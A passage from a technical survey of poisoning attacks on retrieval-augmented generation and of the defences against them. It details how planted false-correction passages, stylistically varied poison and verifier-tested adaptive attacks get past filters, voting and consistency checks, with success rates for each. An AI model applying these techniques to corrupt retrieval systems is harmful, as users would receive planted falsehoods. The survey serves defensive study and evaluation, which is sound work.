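RADAR, which Chen and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, uses the system's own last answer to the same question in place of the model's older training knowledge. A model writes a short answer from each retrieved passage, and an entailment check measures how far these answers support or contradict one another. The system then keeps the set of answers with the lowest total penalty, which a min-cut algorithm finds exactly. Penalties apply for discarding a well-supported answer, keeping one that the others contradict, or keeping only one of two that agree.

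The last answer takes part in this choice as if it were another passage, with a weight that depends on both old and new evidence. If $\pi$ is the average support it had from the previous passages and $L$ its average support from the new ones, the weight for keeping it is

$$S = \frac{\pi L}{\pi L + (1-\pi)(1-L)}.$$

The weight for dropping it comes from the same formula, with contradiction in place of support.

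Suppose that last week eight of ten passages supported the answer "Sam Altman" and one contradicted it. If the proportions are the same today and the contradicting passage was planted to name Tim Cook, the weight for keeping the answer is 0.94 and the weight for dropping it is 0.01. If Altman has left and nine of ten passages name a successor, the weights are 0.31 for keeping and 0.50 for dropping, so RADAR will tend to accept the change.

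The calculation depends only on how many passages agree. The first true report of a new chief executive would also be one passage against eight, and RADAR would probably reject it until other passages repeated the news. An attacker who planted nine passages would produce the same weights as a real change.

Without an attack, RADAR and ordinary RAG both scored 75% on RealTimeQA. On the changing questions, RADAR scored 74% without an attack and ordinary RAG scored 71%, though InstructRAG reached 83% when given its own previous answer. With poison at the top of the results, RADAR was 64% accurate and the attack succeeded 18% of the time, compared with 26% and 53% for ordinary RAG. These averages don't show how quickly RADAR accepts an answer that has just changed.

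### Poison that explains the conflict away

A memory check treats a conflict with the model's knowledge as a warning sign. Some attacks acknowledge this conflict and explain it, just as a genuine correction would. True and false corrections are therefore about equally likely to conflict with the model's knowledge, so the conflict can't be used to distinguish them.

CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses a single poisoned passage that calls the true answer outdated. The attacker has to know the true answer but can get it by asking the system beforehand. In one version of the attack, a language model rewrites the false correction as a connected statement so that it can also mislead the system on related questions. The poisoned passage usually competes with few relevant ones. In a check of 50 Natural Questions items, most had fewer than three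 relevant passages among the top five. The paper reports that CorruptRAG stayed effective against four defences.

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, August 2026) describes a related attack. It uses a passage of at most 100 words that states the false answer, includes the question's key terms, names the true answer as a common mistake, and explains how the supposed mistake arose. For example, a passage about a television season with 23 episodes gives the number as 24 and claims that older lists counted a two-part finale as one episode.

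Zhurekbay and colleagues found that naming the true answer made the attack stronger, even though it might have reminded the model of that answer. Across four models and three question sets, without any defence, the full passage succeeded 75% of the time, and a version with a single sentence of denial instead of the full explanation succeeded 71% of the time. The rate fell to 67% when the passage described a correction without naming the true answer, and to 58% when it asserted the false answer with no denial.

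They then tested DenialRAG and the rewritten version of CorruptRAG against defences, using 100 questions from each of the same three sets. They kept only questions the system answered correctly without poison. The table shows attack success rates in percent, averaged over the three sets.

| Generator | CorruptRAG, no defence | CorruptRAG, TrustRAG | CorruptRAG, Astute RAG | DenialRAG, no defence | DenialRAG, TrustRAG | DenialRAG, Astute RAG |
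|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77 | 72 | 51 | 90 | 56 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72 | 58 | 35 | 86 | 51 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 67 | 29 | 85 | 49 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77 | 61 | 65 | 74 | 41 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 72 | 6 | 69 | 41 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 52 | 36 | 49 | 52 | 26 | 51 |

Newer models don't reliably resist these attacks. Without a defence, CorruptRAG succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 69% to 91% of questions and DenialRAG on 31% to 44%, depending on the question set. These rates are probably somewhat inflated, because a reply counts as a successful attack even if it mentions the false answer only to reject it.

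Astute RAG's results vary widely with the model. It nearly eliminated both attacks with GPT-5.2 but made almost no difference with DeepSeek-V4-flash. With GPT-5.2, all five attacks that Zhurekbay and colleagues tried had success rates between 4% and 12%, whether the passage contained a plain falsehood, an instruction or an elaborate correction. These similar rates suggest that the model mostly answered from memory, whatever the passages contained. If so, it would probably also reject true corrections, but the test included none.

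TrustRAG reduced DenialRAG's success rate from 76% to 44% on average and CorruptRAG's from 74% to 61%. The success rate of plainly written false passages barely changed, falling from 53% to 50%. This conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' results, which show success rates of 9% to 18% with Llama-3.1-8B and one plain false passage per question. Zhurekbay and colleagues report 47% to 54% for the same model and sets of questions. Zhou and colleagues got 47% to 50% when they ran the clustering without the memory check, so the memory check may have worked less well in Zhurekbay and colleagues' later test. Differences in scoring and the choice of questions may also have contributed.

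Three other defences had mixed results. Rephrasing the question before retrieval left DenialRAG at 67% and CorruptRAG at 71%. InstructRAG, which Zhurekbay and colleagues ran as a set of sceptical instructions, left them at 47% and 42%. RobustRAG, which answers from separate groups of passages and combines the results, left them at 18% and 20%. RobustRAG was the most effective of the five defences on average, and it doesn't depend on the model's prior knowledge about the question.

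ToxicRAG, from September 2026, gives the false correction a longer backstory, with up to 15 institutions that supposedly endorse it. Lu and colleagues checked whether a model given only this passage would repeat the false answer, and revised the passage up to twice if it didn't. On Natural Questions, ToxicRAG succeeded 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 73% to 77% for the rewritten CorruptRAG. On MS-MARCO, its lead over the strongest competing attack was at most 4 points. The revisions added little, and citing 5 or 25 institutions worked about as well as citing 15.

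Lu and colleagues tested no defences and used only models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the longer story helps against a memory check. A good test would pair each invented correction with a real one of the same form, about a fact that changed after the model's training. A defence that ignores the passages would reject both, which would show that its low attack success rate did not come from detecting poison.

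## Checking passages against one another

When a model has no reliable memory of a fact, it can check a suspicious passage only against the other retrieved passages. METEORA's verifier tries to do this with running summaries, though contradictions made up less than 2% of its flags. Several other defences use this comparison as their main step, and they work well as long as the clean passages that answer the question outnumber the poisoned ones.

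### The largest consistent group

Suppose the retriever returns five passages for the question of who runs OpenAI. Passages 1, 2 and 3 name Sam Altman, while passages 4 and 5, which an attacker planted, name Tim Cook. If we draw a line between every two passages that contradict each other, each Altman passage is connected to both Cook passages. The largest group with no lines between its members is passages 1, 2 and 3, so the system keeps those and discards passages 4 and 5.

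If the attacker instead planted three of the five passages, the drawing would have the same six lines and the same shape, but the group of three would name Cook and the system would discard the two true passages. No method that uses only agreement can tell these two cases apart, because swapping the true and false answers changes nothing it measures.

Irrelevant passages complicate the count because they contradict nothing and fit into any group. If two passages name Altman, two name Cook and one gives only the address of OpenAI's office, each answer has a consistent group of three, so the system needs another way to choose between them.

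### ReliabilityRAG and its guarantee

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use search rank to break such ties, reasoning that an attacker can more easily get a page into the lower search results than into the top ones. Their system first has the generator answer the question from each passage separately. An entailment check then compares every pair of answers and marks a pair as contradictory if it assigns contradiction a probability above 0.5. The system then finds the largest set of passages with no contradictory pair (a maximum independent set). For 20 passages, it can check all of the roughly one million subsets in milliseconds. If several sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked passages. It generates the final answer from the chosen set.

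When answers are compared instead of passages, the same check works for different kinds of poison. One passage might falsely report that the best-selling phone is "fakePhone", while another contains an instruction to output that word. A model given either passage alone answers "fakePhone", which contradicts the answer "iPhone 14" from other passages.

Shen and colleagues prove two guarantees. One is that if the entailment check never errs and fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, the largest consistent set is exactly the set of clean passages. The clean passages agree with one another, so they form a consistent set containing more than half of all the passages. A consistent set with a poisoned passage can't include any clean ones, so it must be smaller.

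The second guarantee allows for errors, but at most a fifth of the passages may be poisoned. Let $m$ be the number of clean passages, $\epsilon_1$ the chance that the check reports a contradiction between two clean answers, and $\epsilon_2$ the chance that it misses one between a clean and a poisoned answer. The guarantee requires

$$\epsilon_1 < \frac{\mu}{m} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon_2 < \frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)\,e\,m}$$

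for some constants $\mu$ below ½ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with $e \approx 2.718$. The chance that a poisoned passage gets into the largest set then shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows.

With 20 passages, four of them poisoned, and $\mu = ¼$, the proof requires the check to miss no more than about 25% of the contradictions between clean and poisoned answers, and to report false contradictions for fewer than 1.6% of the clean pairs. The second limit is demanding for a classifier that is 91% accurate on an ordinary test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one, and it gets stricter as the number of clean passages grows. The proof also assumes that errors on different pairs are independent. But if three passages yield the answer "Sam Altman", the check compares the same two short texts three times and will probably be right every time or wrong every time.

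Simulations with higher error rates are more encouraging. When 5% of contradictions were false alarms and 20% or 40% of real ones were missed, poisoned passages almost never entered the largest set of passages that didn't contradict one another until about 3 of 10 passages, or 7 of 20, were poisoned.

Shen and colleagues then tested the system on real questions, using ten passages, one of them poisoned. The table gives accuracy in percent when the poisoned passage comes first or last.

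| Generator and questions | System | No attack | Instruction, first | Instruction, last | False statement, first | False statement, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | Ordinary RAG | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 58.6 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| Mistral-7B, RealTimeQA | Ordinary RAG | 64 | 49 | 12 | 43 | 17 |
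| Mistral-7B, RealTimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 68 | 60 | 70 | 70 |

The defence barely reduced accuracy when there was no attack, and it recovered most of the accuracy lost under attack. With four of ten passages poisoned, the defended system answered about 52% of the RealTimeQA questions correctly.

That last result comes from an unusually favourable collection. For the tests with several poisoned passages, Shen and colleagues replaced every clean passage that lacked the correct answer with a rephrased copy of one that contained it. In the original search results, only 31% of the passages for Natural Questions and 26% of those for RealTimeQA contained the answer word for word. Ten typical passages would include about three that state it. Because the system drops passages from which the model can't answer, three poisoned passages could tie with the clean ones and four could prevail, even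 though most of the retrieved passages were clean.

The experiments also provide little evidence on whether rank indicates reliability. A re-ranker ordered the passages by relevance, but the researchers put the poison in whatever position they wanted to test. A PoisonedRAG passage contains the question itself, so it would probably rank near the top for relevance, and the tie-break would then favour the attacker.

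For 50 passages, Shen and colleagues use a sampling version of their method that draws 20 random pairs of passages, generates an answer from each pair and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. In the draw, each passage has 90% of the weight of the one ranked above it. The top passage appears in about 19% of the pairs, while the fiftieth has about a 2% chance of appearing in at least one of the 20. With Mistral-7B on RealTimeQA, the attack success rate fell from about 22% to 1% as the poisoned passage moved from first place to last. Much of that drop must occur because the sample rarely includes the last passage.

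In a presentation of the work, Shen and colleagues list ambiguous questions and the lack of a consistent majority among its limitations. For example, an old but genuine article that names a previous chief executive contradicts the newer genuine articles.

### Voting on separate answers

RobustRAG had the lowest average attack success rates in Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests of false corrections. As Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, it divides the retrieved passages into groups, sometimes of just one passage, and has the generator answer from each group separately, rather than looking for contradictions. A poisoned passage can then affect only its own group's answer.

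With simple vote counting, "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" would count as different answers, so RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer. It drops the rare keywords, then gives the model the question and the remaining keywords without any passages. Another version, for longer texts, adds up the probabilities from each group of passages for each possible next token. No group can add more than 1 to a token's total, so a few poisoned groups have limited influence.

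RobustRAG probably resists false corrections because it reads each passage separately. A passage that calls other sources outdated can discredit them only if the model reads them together. When the model reads that passage alone, it gets the answer "Tim Cook", which the answers from the other passages outvote. As with RADAR, the first true report of a change would also be outvoted.

Xiang and colleagues also provide a certificate for individual questions. For a fixed number $k'$ of poisoned passages, it guarantees a minimum answer quality whatever those passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows the whole system. A measured attack success rate, by contrast, covers only the attacks that someone tried.

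The multiple-choice case shows how it works. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and the attacker can plant one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked clean passage. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the votes for the two leading answers among the nine remaining passages, the leading answer is safe when

$$v_1 - v_2 > k'.$$

If five passages name Altman, two name someone else and two give no answer, the lead is three, and one planted passage can't overturn it. If only one passage names Altman and the other eight give no answer, the lead is one, so the attacker can tie the vote and there is no certificate. The keyword version finds the keywords the attacker could add or remove, tries every combination, and records the worst resulting answer.

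On RealTimeQA, RobustRAG was 71% accurate without an attack, about the same as ordinary RAG, and had certificates for 38% of the questions. For the other 33% that it answered correctly, an attack might succeed. The main tests allowed one poisoned passage in ten. In trials with actual attacks, the attacks' success rate fell from over 90% to around 10%.

The certificate gives no protection once poisoned passages outnumber the useful clean ones, because the attacker's answer then wins the vote. Xiang and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit, since a person given only the same passages couldn't find the right answer either. They also refuse to rely on rank or dates, which attackers can manipulate. Xiang later co-authored ReliabilityRAG, which does rely on rank, so researchers have not settled whether a defence should use it.

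In Wei and colleagues' comparison, where planted passages could fill all five places, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 71% to 91% of questions against RobustRAG with GPT-4o. Their results also show that reading passages separately reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, where answers combine several documents. Without poison, RobustRAG was 43% accurate, compared with 81% for ordinary RAG.

### Comparing claims instead of answers

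A long answer, such as a biography, contains many claims, and a passage may be right about some and wrong about others. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a defence unrelated to the attack of the same name, therefore compares individual sentences.

The system retrieves 20 passages and treats each sentence as a claim. It pairs claims that come from different passages and share enough words, then uses an entailment check to test whether one supports or contradicts the other. It also searches for evidence against the leading claims. A claim scores higher if more claims from other passages support it, with smaller bonuses for trusted web domains and high retrieval scores. The system then removes claims one at a time as long as this makes the remaining set more consistent and better supported.

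A gate then decides whether to use the retrieved evidence at all. If $E_{\text{supp}}$ and $E_{\text{contr}}$ are the numbers of supporting and contradictory pairs that remain, the contradiction ratio is

$$r = \frac{E_{\text{contr}}}{E_{\text{supp}} + E_{\text{contr}}}.$$

Eighteen supporting pairs and two contradictory ones give a contradiction ratio of 0.1. The gate opens only if this ratio is low enough and the claims come from enough different domains. Otherwise, the model answers from its own knowledge.

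To test the defence, Eletter and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini make small edits to genuine passages, such as changing a date, reversing a claim or inventing a committee. The table shows factuality scores out of 100 with GPT-4o-mini as the generator, averaged over four sets of questions, and how often the gate opened.

| | All passages clean | Half edited | All edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without retrieval | 75.9 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
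| Ordinary RAG | 85.3 | 53.9 | 39.9 |
| MIRAGE | 87.6 | 83.4 | 78.0 |
| Questions for which the gate opened | 87.2% | 48.6% | 0% |

When half of the passages were edited, MIRAGE scored 7.5 points higher than the model without retrieval, so it was using true evidence from a contaminated set. This is hard to show for TrustRAG. When all the passages were edited, the gate never opened, and MIRAGE's score of 78.0 came from the model's memory.

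But the gate's success on fully edited evidence depends on how the researchers made the errors. GPT-4o-mini edited each passage separately, so the errors differ and may contradict one another. If an attacker planted the same false answer in five passages, those passages would support one another. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated misinformation may appear trustworthy to the system.

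Much of the defence's benefit seems to come from the domain requirement. On fully edited evidence, removing it lowered the score from 78.0 to 57.3, while removing the limit on contradictions lowered it only to 74.2. An attacker could get around a domain count by publishing on several sites. And if a company keeps all its documents on one site, its evidence could never pass a gate that requires two domains.

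The entailment check also misses some disagreements. Two people labelled 150 pairs of claims, and the check recognised 71% of the pairs they judged unsupported.

### Comparing entities, intent and relations

*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to extract each document's apparent purpose, the entities it mentions, and the relations between them. The entities and relations form a small network. For a question about which French pilot flew the aircraft *L'Oiseau Blanc*, the network from a correct document is densely connected, while the one from a poisoned document has isolated parts.

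SeCon-RAG filters documents before and after retrieval. The first filter looks for tight clusters of similar documents, much as TrustRAG does, and uses a language model to compare each document's network with those of a few hand-picked correct documents. It discards a document only if both tests flag it, to avoid losing good evidence. After retrieval, a model checks whether each document fits the question, the other documents and the model's own knowledge, and removes misleading information before answering.

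Si and colleagues report that the system outperformed earlier defences across several models and question sets, but its design has weaknesses. Its cluster test, like TrustRAG's, misses a lone poisoned document, so that document passes the first filter even if the network comparison flags it. AuthChain is designed to link everything in the question, so its documents should produce the dense network that the comparison treats as a sign of truth. The system also needs reference documents that somebody has verified in advance.

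### Searching again for each candidate answer

ShieldRAG, by Wei and colleagues, takes possible answers from the first set of passages and looks for new evidence on each answer. It begins by dropping passages that share too few words with the question, or so many that the question may have been pasted into them. The generator then writes a candidate answer from each remaining passage. For each candidate, the model rewrites the question to include that answer and searches the same collection again, leaving out the passages that supplied the candidates.

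The model selects the relevant and well-supported claims from the second set of passages. It also generates a text about the question from its internal knowledge, then answers using the selected claims and this text. It doesn't receive the candidate answers at this stage.

In one example, someone asks where the San Jose Sharks play. The second search returns a poisoned passage naming Levi's Stadium and a clean one stating that the team moved to what is now SAP Center in 1993. The model keeps the clean statement, which matches its own knowledge. In another example, about how many seasons *The O.C.* had, the second search finds nothing useful, and the model answers correctly from memory alone.

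Wei and colleagues planted one to five documents per question, choosing the attack at random for each document. The table shows ShieldRAG's accuracy and attack success rate (in percent, separated by a slash) with Llama-3.1-8B and five retrieved passages.

| Questions | Model alone | No poison | 1 planted | 2 planted | 3 planted | 4 planted | 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 81 | 87 | 84 / 3 | 83 / 3 | 85 / 5 | 79 / 4 | 77 / 5 |
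| MS-MARCO | 82 | 90 | 87 / 5 | 88 / 6 | 86 / 7 | 82 / 8 | 80 / 10 |
| HotpotQA | 56 | 63 | 64 / 9 | 65 / 8 | 63 / 10 | 59 / 12 | 57 / 14 |

These are the best results in the comparison. With five planted documents, ordinary RAG answered 30% of Natural Questions correctly and the attack succeeded 64% of the time, while TrustRAG answered 68% correctly and the attack succeeded 13% of the time. With up to three planted documents, ShieldRAG outperformed the model alone on all three question sets, by 2 to 9 points. With five, it was slightly worse than the model alone on two of them, so retrieval no longer gave an overall benefit.

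Wei and colleagues also tested the system on Natural Questions with five planted documents, removing or changing one part at a time.

| Version | Accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 77% | 5% |
| No word-overlap filter | 70% | 12% |
| One candidate from all passages together | 60% | 22% |
| Candidate-source passages allowed in the second search | 64% | 19% |
| Unselected passages given to the generator | 62% | 10% |
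| No text from the model's own knowledge | 68% | 14% |
| Candidate answers added to the final prompt | 72% | 13% |
| Candidate answers instead of second-round evidence | 58% | 33% |

Writing separate candidate answers was the most important search step. If the model reads all the passages together, the poisoned ones can lead it to a single false candidate, and the system then searches for evidence only on that candidate. Showing the model the candidate answers at the end also helped the attacker, because it reintroduced the false answer.

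The second search still returned at least one poisoned document for 58% of the questions, compared with 96% when the system allowed passages that had supplied a candidate back in. One reason is that a search for "Tim Cook chief executive of OpenAI" is well suited to finding the attacker's other documents. Another is that the system excludes only passages that supplied a candidate, so the second search can still find poisoned passages that the first filter rejected. In a separate test on HotpotQA, only about one of the five planted documents per question survived the first filter, which left most of the others available to the second search.

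The attack still succeeded on only 5% of the Natural Questions items. Claim selection explains part of this gap between exposure and success, but the model's own knowledge, which covers 81% of these questions, also helped.

### When only one passage has the answer

Comparison needs at least two independent sources, and many facts have only one. For example, an attacker could plant a passage naming Delaware as the governing law of a marketing contract whose only clause on the subject names Nevada.

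ReliabilityRAG finds one passage on each side and keeps the higher-ranked one. RobustRAG gets a one-to-one tie and can't issue a certificate. MIRAGE may block retrieval because it finds too little support or too few domains, and the model then has to answer from memory, which doesn't include the contract.

ShieldRAG could do worse than chance. It excludes the Nevada clause from the second search because that clause supplies a candidate answer. Unless another document repeats the fact, the final step then has no true evidence to use. If an attacker has planted two Delaware passages, the second search might still find one of them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs enough clean evidence in the collection, but they don't discuss this case.

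Public facts can have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the CorruptRAG researchers' check, most Natural Questions items had fewer than three relevant passages, so two planted passages would often be enough to match or outnumber them.

### Poison spread over differing passages

*Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) presents an attack designed to get past clustering filters such as TrustRAG's. A language model writes four passages that give the same false answer in different styles and for different reasons, with a limit on how much wording any two can share. A fifth passage casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer, for example by suggesting that the evidence is of uncertain origin, and reports a later check that supports the false answer. Unlike a CorruptRAG passage, it never names the true answer.

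They compared this with PoisonedRAG, using five planted and five retrieved passages. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three generators with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacker had no access to the retriever.

| Defence | HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG | HotpotQA, Divide and Doubt | Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | Natural Questions, Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
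| None | 90 | 91 | 90 | 88 |
| TrustRAG | 2 | 29 | 4 | 18 |
| SeCon-RAG | 2 | 26 | 4 | 19 |
| RobustRAG | 68 | 70 | 50 | 45 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93 | 92 | 92 | 91 |

ReliabilityRAG gave no protection against either attack. This is consistent with its guarantee, which doesn't apply when nearly every retrieved passage is poisoned. Once most of the passages are poisoned, the system removes any true ones that are left. RobustRAG did somewhat better, but still failed on about half or more of the questions.

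TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG stopped PoisonedRAG almost completely but were much weaker against the new attack. Their results are so similar that SeCon-RAG's analysis of entities and relations seems to add little here to the clustering that both systems use. When the attack limited shared wording, 90% of the retrieved poisoned passages survived the clustering filter, compared with 43% without the limits. Using one of the planted passages to cast doubt, rather than to repeat the false answer, raised the attack's average success rate across all the systems tested by about 7 points.

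Even so, more than 70% of these attacks failed against TrustRAG. The poisoned passages differ in style but all give the same answer, so a check that compares meaning can group them. However, true passages from independent sources also differ in style and agree on the answer, which makes them hard to distinguish from poisoned ones.

### Fact-checkers that search a poisoned collection

A system could send a disputed claim to a separate fact-checker, but this helps only if the fact-checker has better evidence. *ADMIT* (2025) describes an attack on fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence from a collection, in which the attacker plants a few passages per claim. Across four sets of claims, 11 language models and four retrievers, the attack outperformed earlier ones in cases where at least half of the retrieved passages were clean. It also remained effective against reasoning models, fact-checking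 agents and defences that consolidate conflicting knowledge.

These results matter for ShieldRAG and for MIRAGE's search for counter-evidence, because a second search of the same collection can find more of the attacker's text. They also show that a model reading conflicting passages together can reach the wrong verdict even when half of them are clean. *ADMIT* does not test the contradiction graph or the separate voting that would make better use of the clean passages. A fact-checker could search a collection that the attacker can't write to, such as a court's register of filed contracts, but most private facts have no such second record.

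## When the attacker knows how passages are checked

Most detection rates reported so far come from tests on fixed poison, meaning passages that researchers did not adapt to the defence being tested. An attacker who knows the defence can change the poisoned passages to get past it, which is called an *adaptive attack*. For example, the *Divide and Doubt* attack was designed to get past clustering filters.

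### Testing passages before planting them

A verifier is usually an ordinary language model with a prompt, and an attacker can run a similar one privately. For example, METEORA's code is public, and anyone can download the model its verifier uses. An attacker could try several versions of a poisoned passage on the copy and plant only one that passes. Recall on a fixed set of poisoned passages doesn't account for this, because it measures how often a filter catches passages that weren't tested against a verifier first.

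If each version passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ versions passes is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each version of a passage passes with probability $p = 0.5$, close to the rate at which METEORA's verifier let poison through, at least one of five versions will pass 97% of the time. With $p = 0.1$, at least one of 22 versions will pass about 90% of the time. The attacker still plants only one passage, and clustering filters miss single passages.

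Real attempts are not independent, because every version makes the same false claim. A verifier may reject every passage that names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, because it has the correct answer, but accept almost any passage that names Delaware when the question is about a private contract it has no information about. Suppose the chance of passing is 0.9 for half of the questions and 0.1 for the other half. The average is still 0.5, but five attempts now produce at least one pass for only about 70% of the questions.

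The attacker's copy of the verifier may differ from the real one, so a passage that passes in private can fail later. But attackers can learn from failed versions and improve their later attempts. Even if a passage passes the real verifier, the generator must still accept the false claim for the attack to work.

*Ranking Free RAG* reports no adaptive test of METEORA and warns in its impact statement that new types of attack may bypass the defence. An attacker wouldn't know the exact rationales or the verifier's summaries of other passages. But METEORA generates the rationales from the question alone, so an attacker who can guess the question can produce similar ones.

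### An attacker who knows ShieldRAG's filter

Wei and colleagues, who developed ShieldRAG, ran an adaptive test against the filter that drops passages sharing too few or too many words with the question. They assumed that the attacker knew the retriever and the filter's limits. They planted five documents for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and had GPT-4o rewrite them to fall within those limits, with a fixed number of attempts per question. The generator was Llama-3.1-8B.

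| Rewriting attempts per question | Accuracy | Attack success | Poisoned documents kept by the first filter, per question | Questions with poison in the second search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 20% | 1.07 | 56% |
| 1 | 53% | 22% | 1.41 | 61% |
| 5 | 51% | 25% | 1.89 | 64% |
| 10 | 51% | 27% | 2.27 | 65% |

With ten attempts, the attacker got more than twice as many poisoned documents past the first filter, but attack success rose by only 7 percentage points. The increase is probably real, since success rates in three runs with unadapted poison ranged only from 17% to 20%. Removing the filter altogether had a similar effect in the earlier test on Natural Questions, so this is about as much as an attacker could expect to gain by defeating it.

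This test targets a count of shared words, not the steps that judge meaning. With ten attempts, 65% of the questions had poisoned evidence in the second search, but only 27% ended with the attacker's answer. As before, claim selection and the model's own knowledge probably explain much of the gap, and the rewriting was not designed to get past either. The attacker also had few attempts, an average of two per document. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attackers who learn from the system's final answers or who coordinate documents across its second searches.

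### Poison trained on stand-in models

An attacker can train a model to write better drafts instead of testing them individually. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model to write poison that still works after ordinary processing, such as splitting documents into passages. During training, small public models stood in for the target system, which the attacker could neither inspect nor query.

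The resulting texts averaged 31 words, and the researchers planted one per question. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the attack succeeded 86% to 92% of the time, depending on the generator. The generators included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is far larger than the stand-in models. With a Llama 3 generator, the attack's success rate was 88%, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the next best attack. Rephrasing the users' questions lowered the attack's success rate to 81%, and in a test with a re-ranker it was 78%.

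These results show that an attacker doesn't need a copy of the generator to mislead it. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether the poison would pass a semantic verifier, only whether it survived perplexity checks, re-ranking and rephrasing. The set-up also favoured the attacker because the generator received just three passages. One of the poisoned texts repeats the false answer in each of its three short sentences, which a careful verifier might flag.

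### Reducing passages to plain claims

Cordon-MAS, a defence published in May 2026, assumes that poison like Confundo's will be retrieved and tries to limit its effect. A model can detect a contradiction and still repeat the planted claim, so Yu and colleagues keep retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer.

The system has four components, which all used the same language model in the main tests. An extractor reduces the passages to claims, each with a subject, a relation, an object and a source. For example, it reduces "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" to "Coltsfoot", "supports" and "sleep", dropping the appeal to research. An auditor then rejects suspicious claims, a gate decides whether the remaining ones are sufficient, and a synthesiser writes the answer from those claims alone.

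The auditor looks for claims that have little support but a large effect on the answer. It calculates a risk score,

$$R = I\,(1-S),$$

where $S$ is the share of claims about the same subject from other documents that agree with this one, and $I$ measures how much the answer changes without it. The auditor rejects a claim if $R$ is above 0.65. Suppose one passage names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, four name Sam Altman, and $I$ is 0.9 for the Cook claim. Nothing supports that claim, so its risk is 0.9 and the auditor rejects it. A true claim that appears in only one document, such as the Nevada clause in a marketing contract, can get the same score.

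Yu and colleagues tested the system on five question sets, with about 50 questions from each and ten retrieved passages per question. Attack success with Confundo-style poison averaged 27.5% for ordinary RAG, 14.3% for RobustRAG and 2.1% for Cordon-MAS. The largest drop was on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where attack success fell from 62% to 2%.

The 2.1% average attack success rate is probably too optimistic. A second run on SciFact, with 100 questions and a different random seed, gave 26.5% instead of 2%. The system also refused to answer 40% of questions when no documents were poisoned, and a system that often refuses will repeat fewer false claims. The extractor found a claim for the auditor to judge in only 28% of the retrieved poisoned documents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that attack success could rise if the extractor missed fewer claims.

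Removing persuasive wording also provides little protection by itself. In a comparison of the components, attacks succeeded 6% of the time against the full system and 41% of the time without the auditor, even though the synthesiser still received only extracted claims. The extractor can remove an invented endorsement or the story behind a false correction, but it has to keep the claim itself, such as "Tim Cook is chief executive of OpenAI", which is all the attacker needs the system to repeat.

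### Planted documents that support one another

The auditor relies mainly on agreement between documents, which an attacker can fake. If four passages name Cook and two name Altman, three of the five other claims support each Cook claim. With $I$ still at 0.9, the risk falls to 0.36 and the claim passes. Repetition should also lower $I$, because removing one of several identical claims hardly changes the answer.

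Yu and colleagues tested three attacks on this design. Planted claims that imitated ordinary ones passed the audit 31.5% of the time. The rate was 57.3% when the documents also contained contradictory evidence to confuse the gate, and 70.3% when several documents supported one another. This last attack got through the whole system 63.3% of the time.

Yu and colleagues also report that such documents had an attack success rate of 46.9% on SciFact, which fell to 26.5% when the auditor could use the model's own knowledge. Another comparison in their paper gives only 8% to 10% for the same kind of attack, but they estimated those rates by scaling other results.

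False corrections also remained a problem. With five CorruptRAG documents per question, attack success on SciFact was 62% for ordinary RAG and 26% for Cordon-MAS, even with the improved auditor. On Natural Questions it fell from 10% to zero. The test can't show whether the SciFact attacks succeeded because of the correction story or because five documents agreed. Agreement between the documents seems more likely, since the synthesiser never receives the original story.

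### Looking for influence instead of meaning

Poisoned passages may be easier to detect by their effect inside the model than by their content. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025; appeared at ICML 2026) argues that a few poisoned passages can override a clean majority only if they influence the answer unusually strongly. It estimates this influence from *attention*, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one.

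If $A_{ij}$ is the average attention from answer token $i$ to input token $j$, the share of passage $z_t$ is

$$a_t = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j \in z_t} A_{ij}}{\sum_s \sum_i \sum_{j \in z_s} A_{ij}}.$$

The denominator is the total attention to all the retrieved passages. Other versions count only the five or ten most-attended tokens in each passage, so that long passages don't get a higher share just for their length. The filter calculates the variance of the shares, in percent, and removes the passage with the largest share if the variance is above 26.2. It repeats this until the variance is low enough or it has removed as many passages as allowed.

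With ten passages, equal influence would give each a share of 10%. If one has 28% and the others 8% each, the variance is

$$\frac{18^2 + 9 \times 2^2}{10} = 36,$$

and the filter removes the passage with 28%. If the largest share is 22% and the others are equal, the variance is only 16, and all ten stay. To escape the filter in this simple case, a single poisoned passage has to change the answer with no more than about a quarter of the attention.

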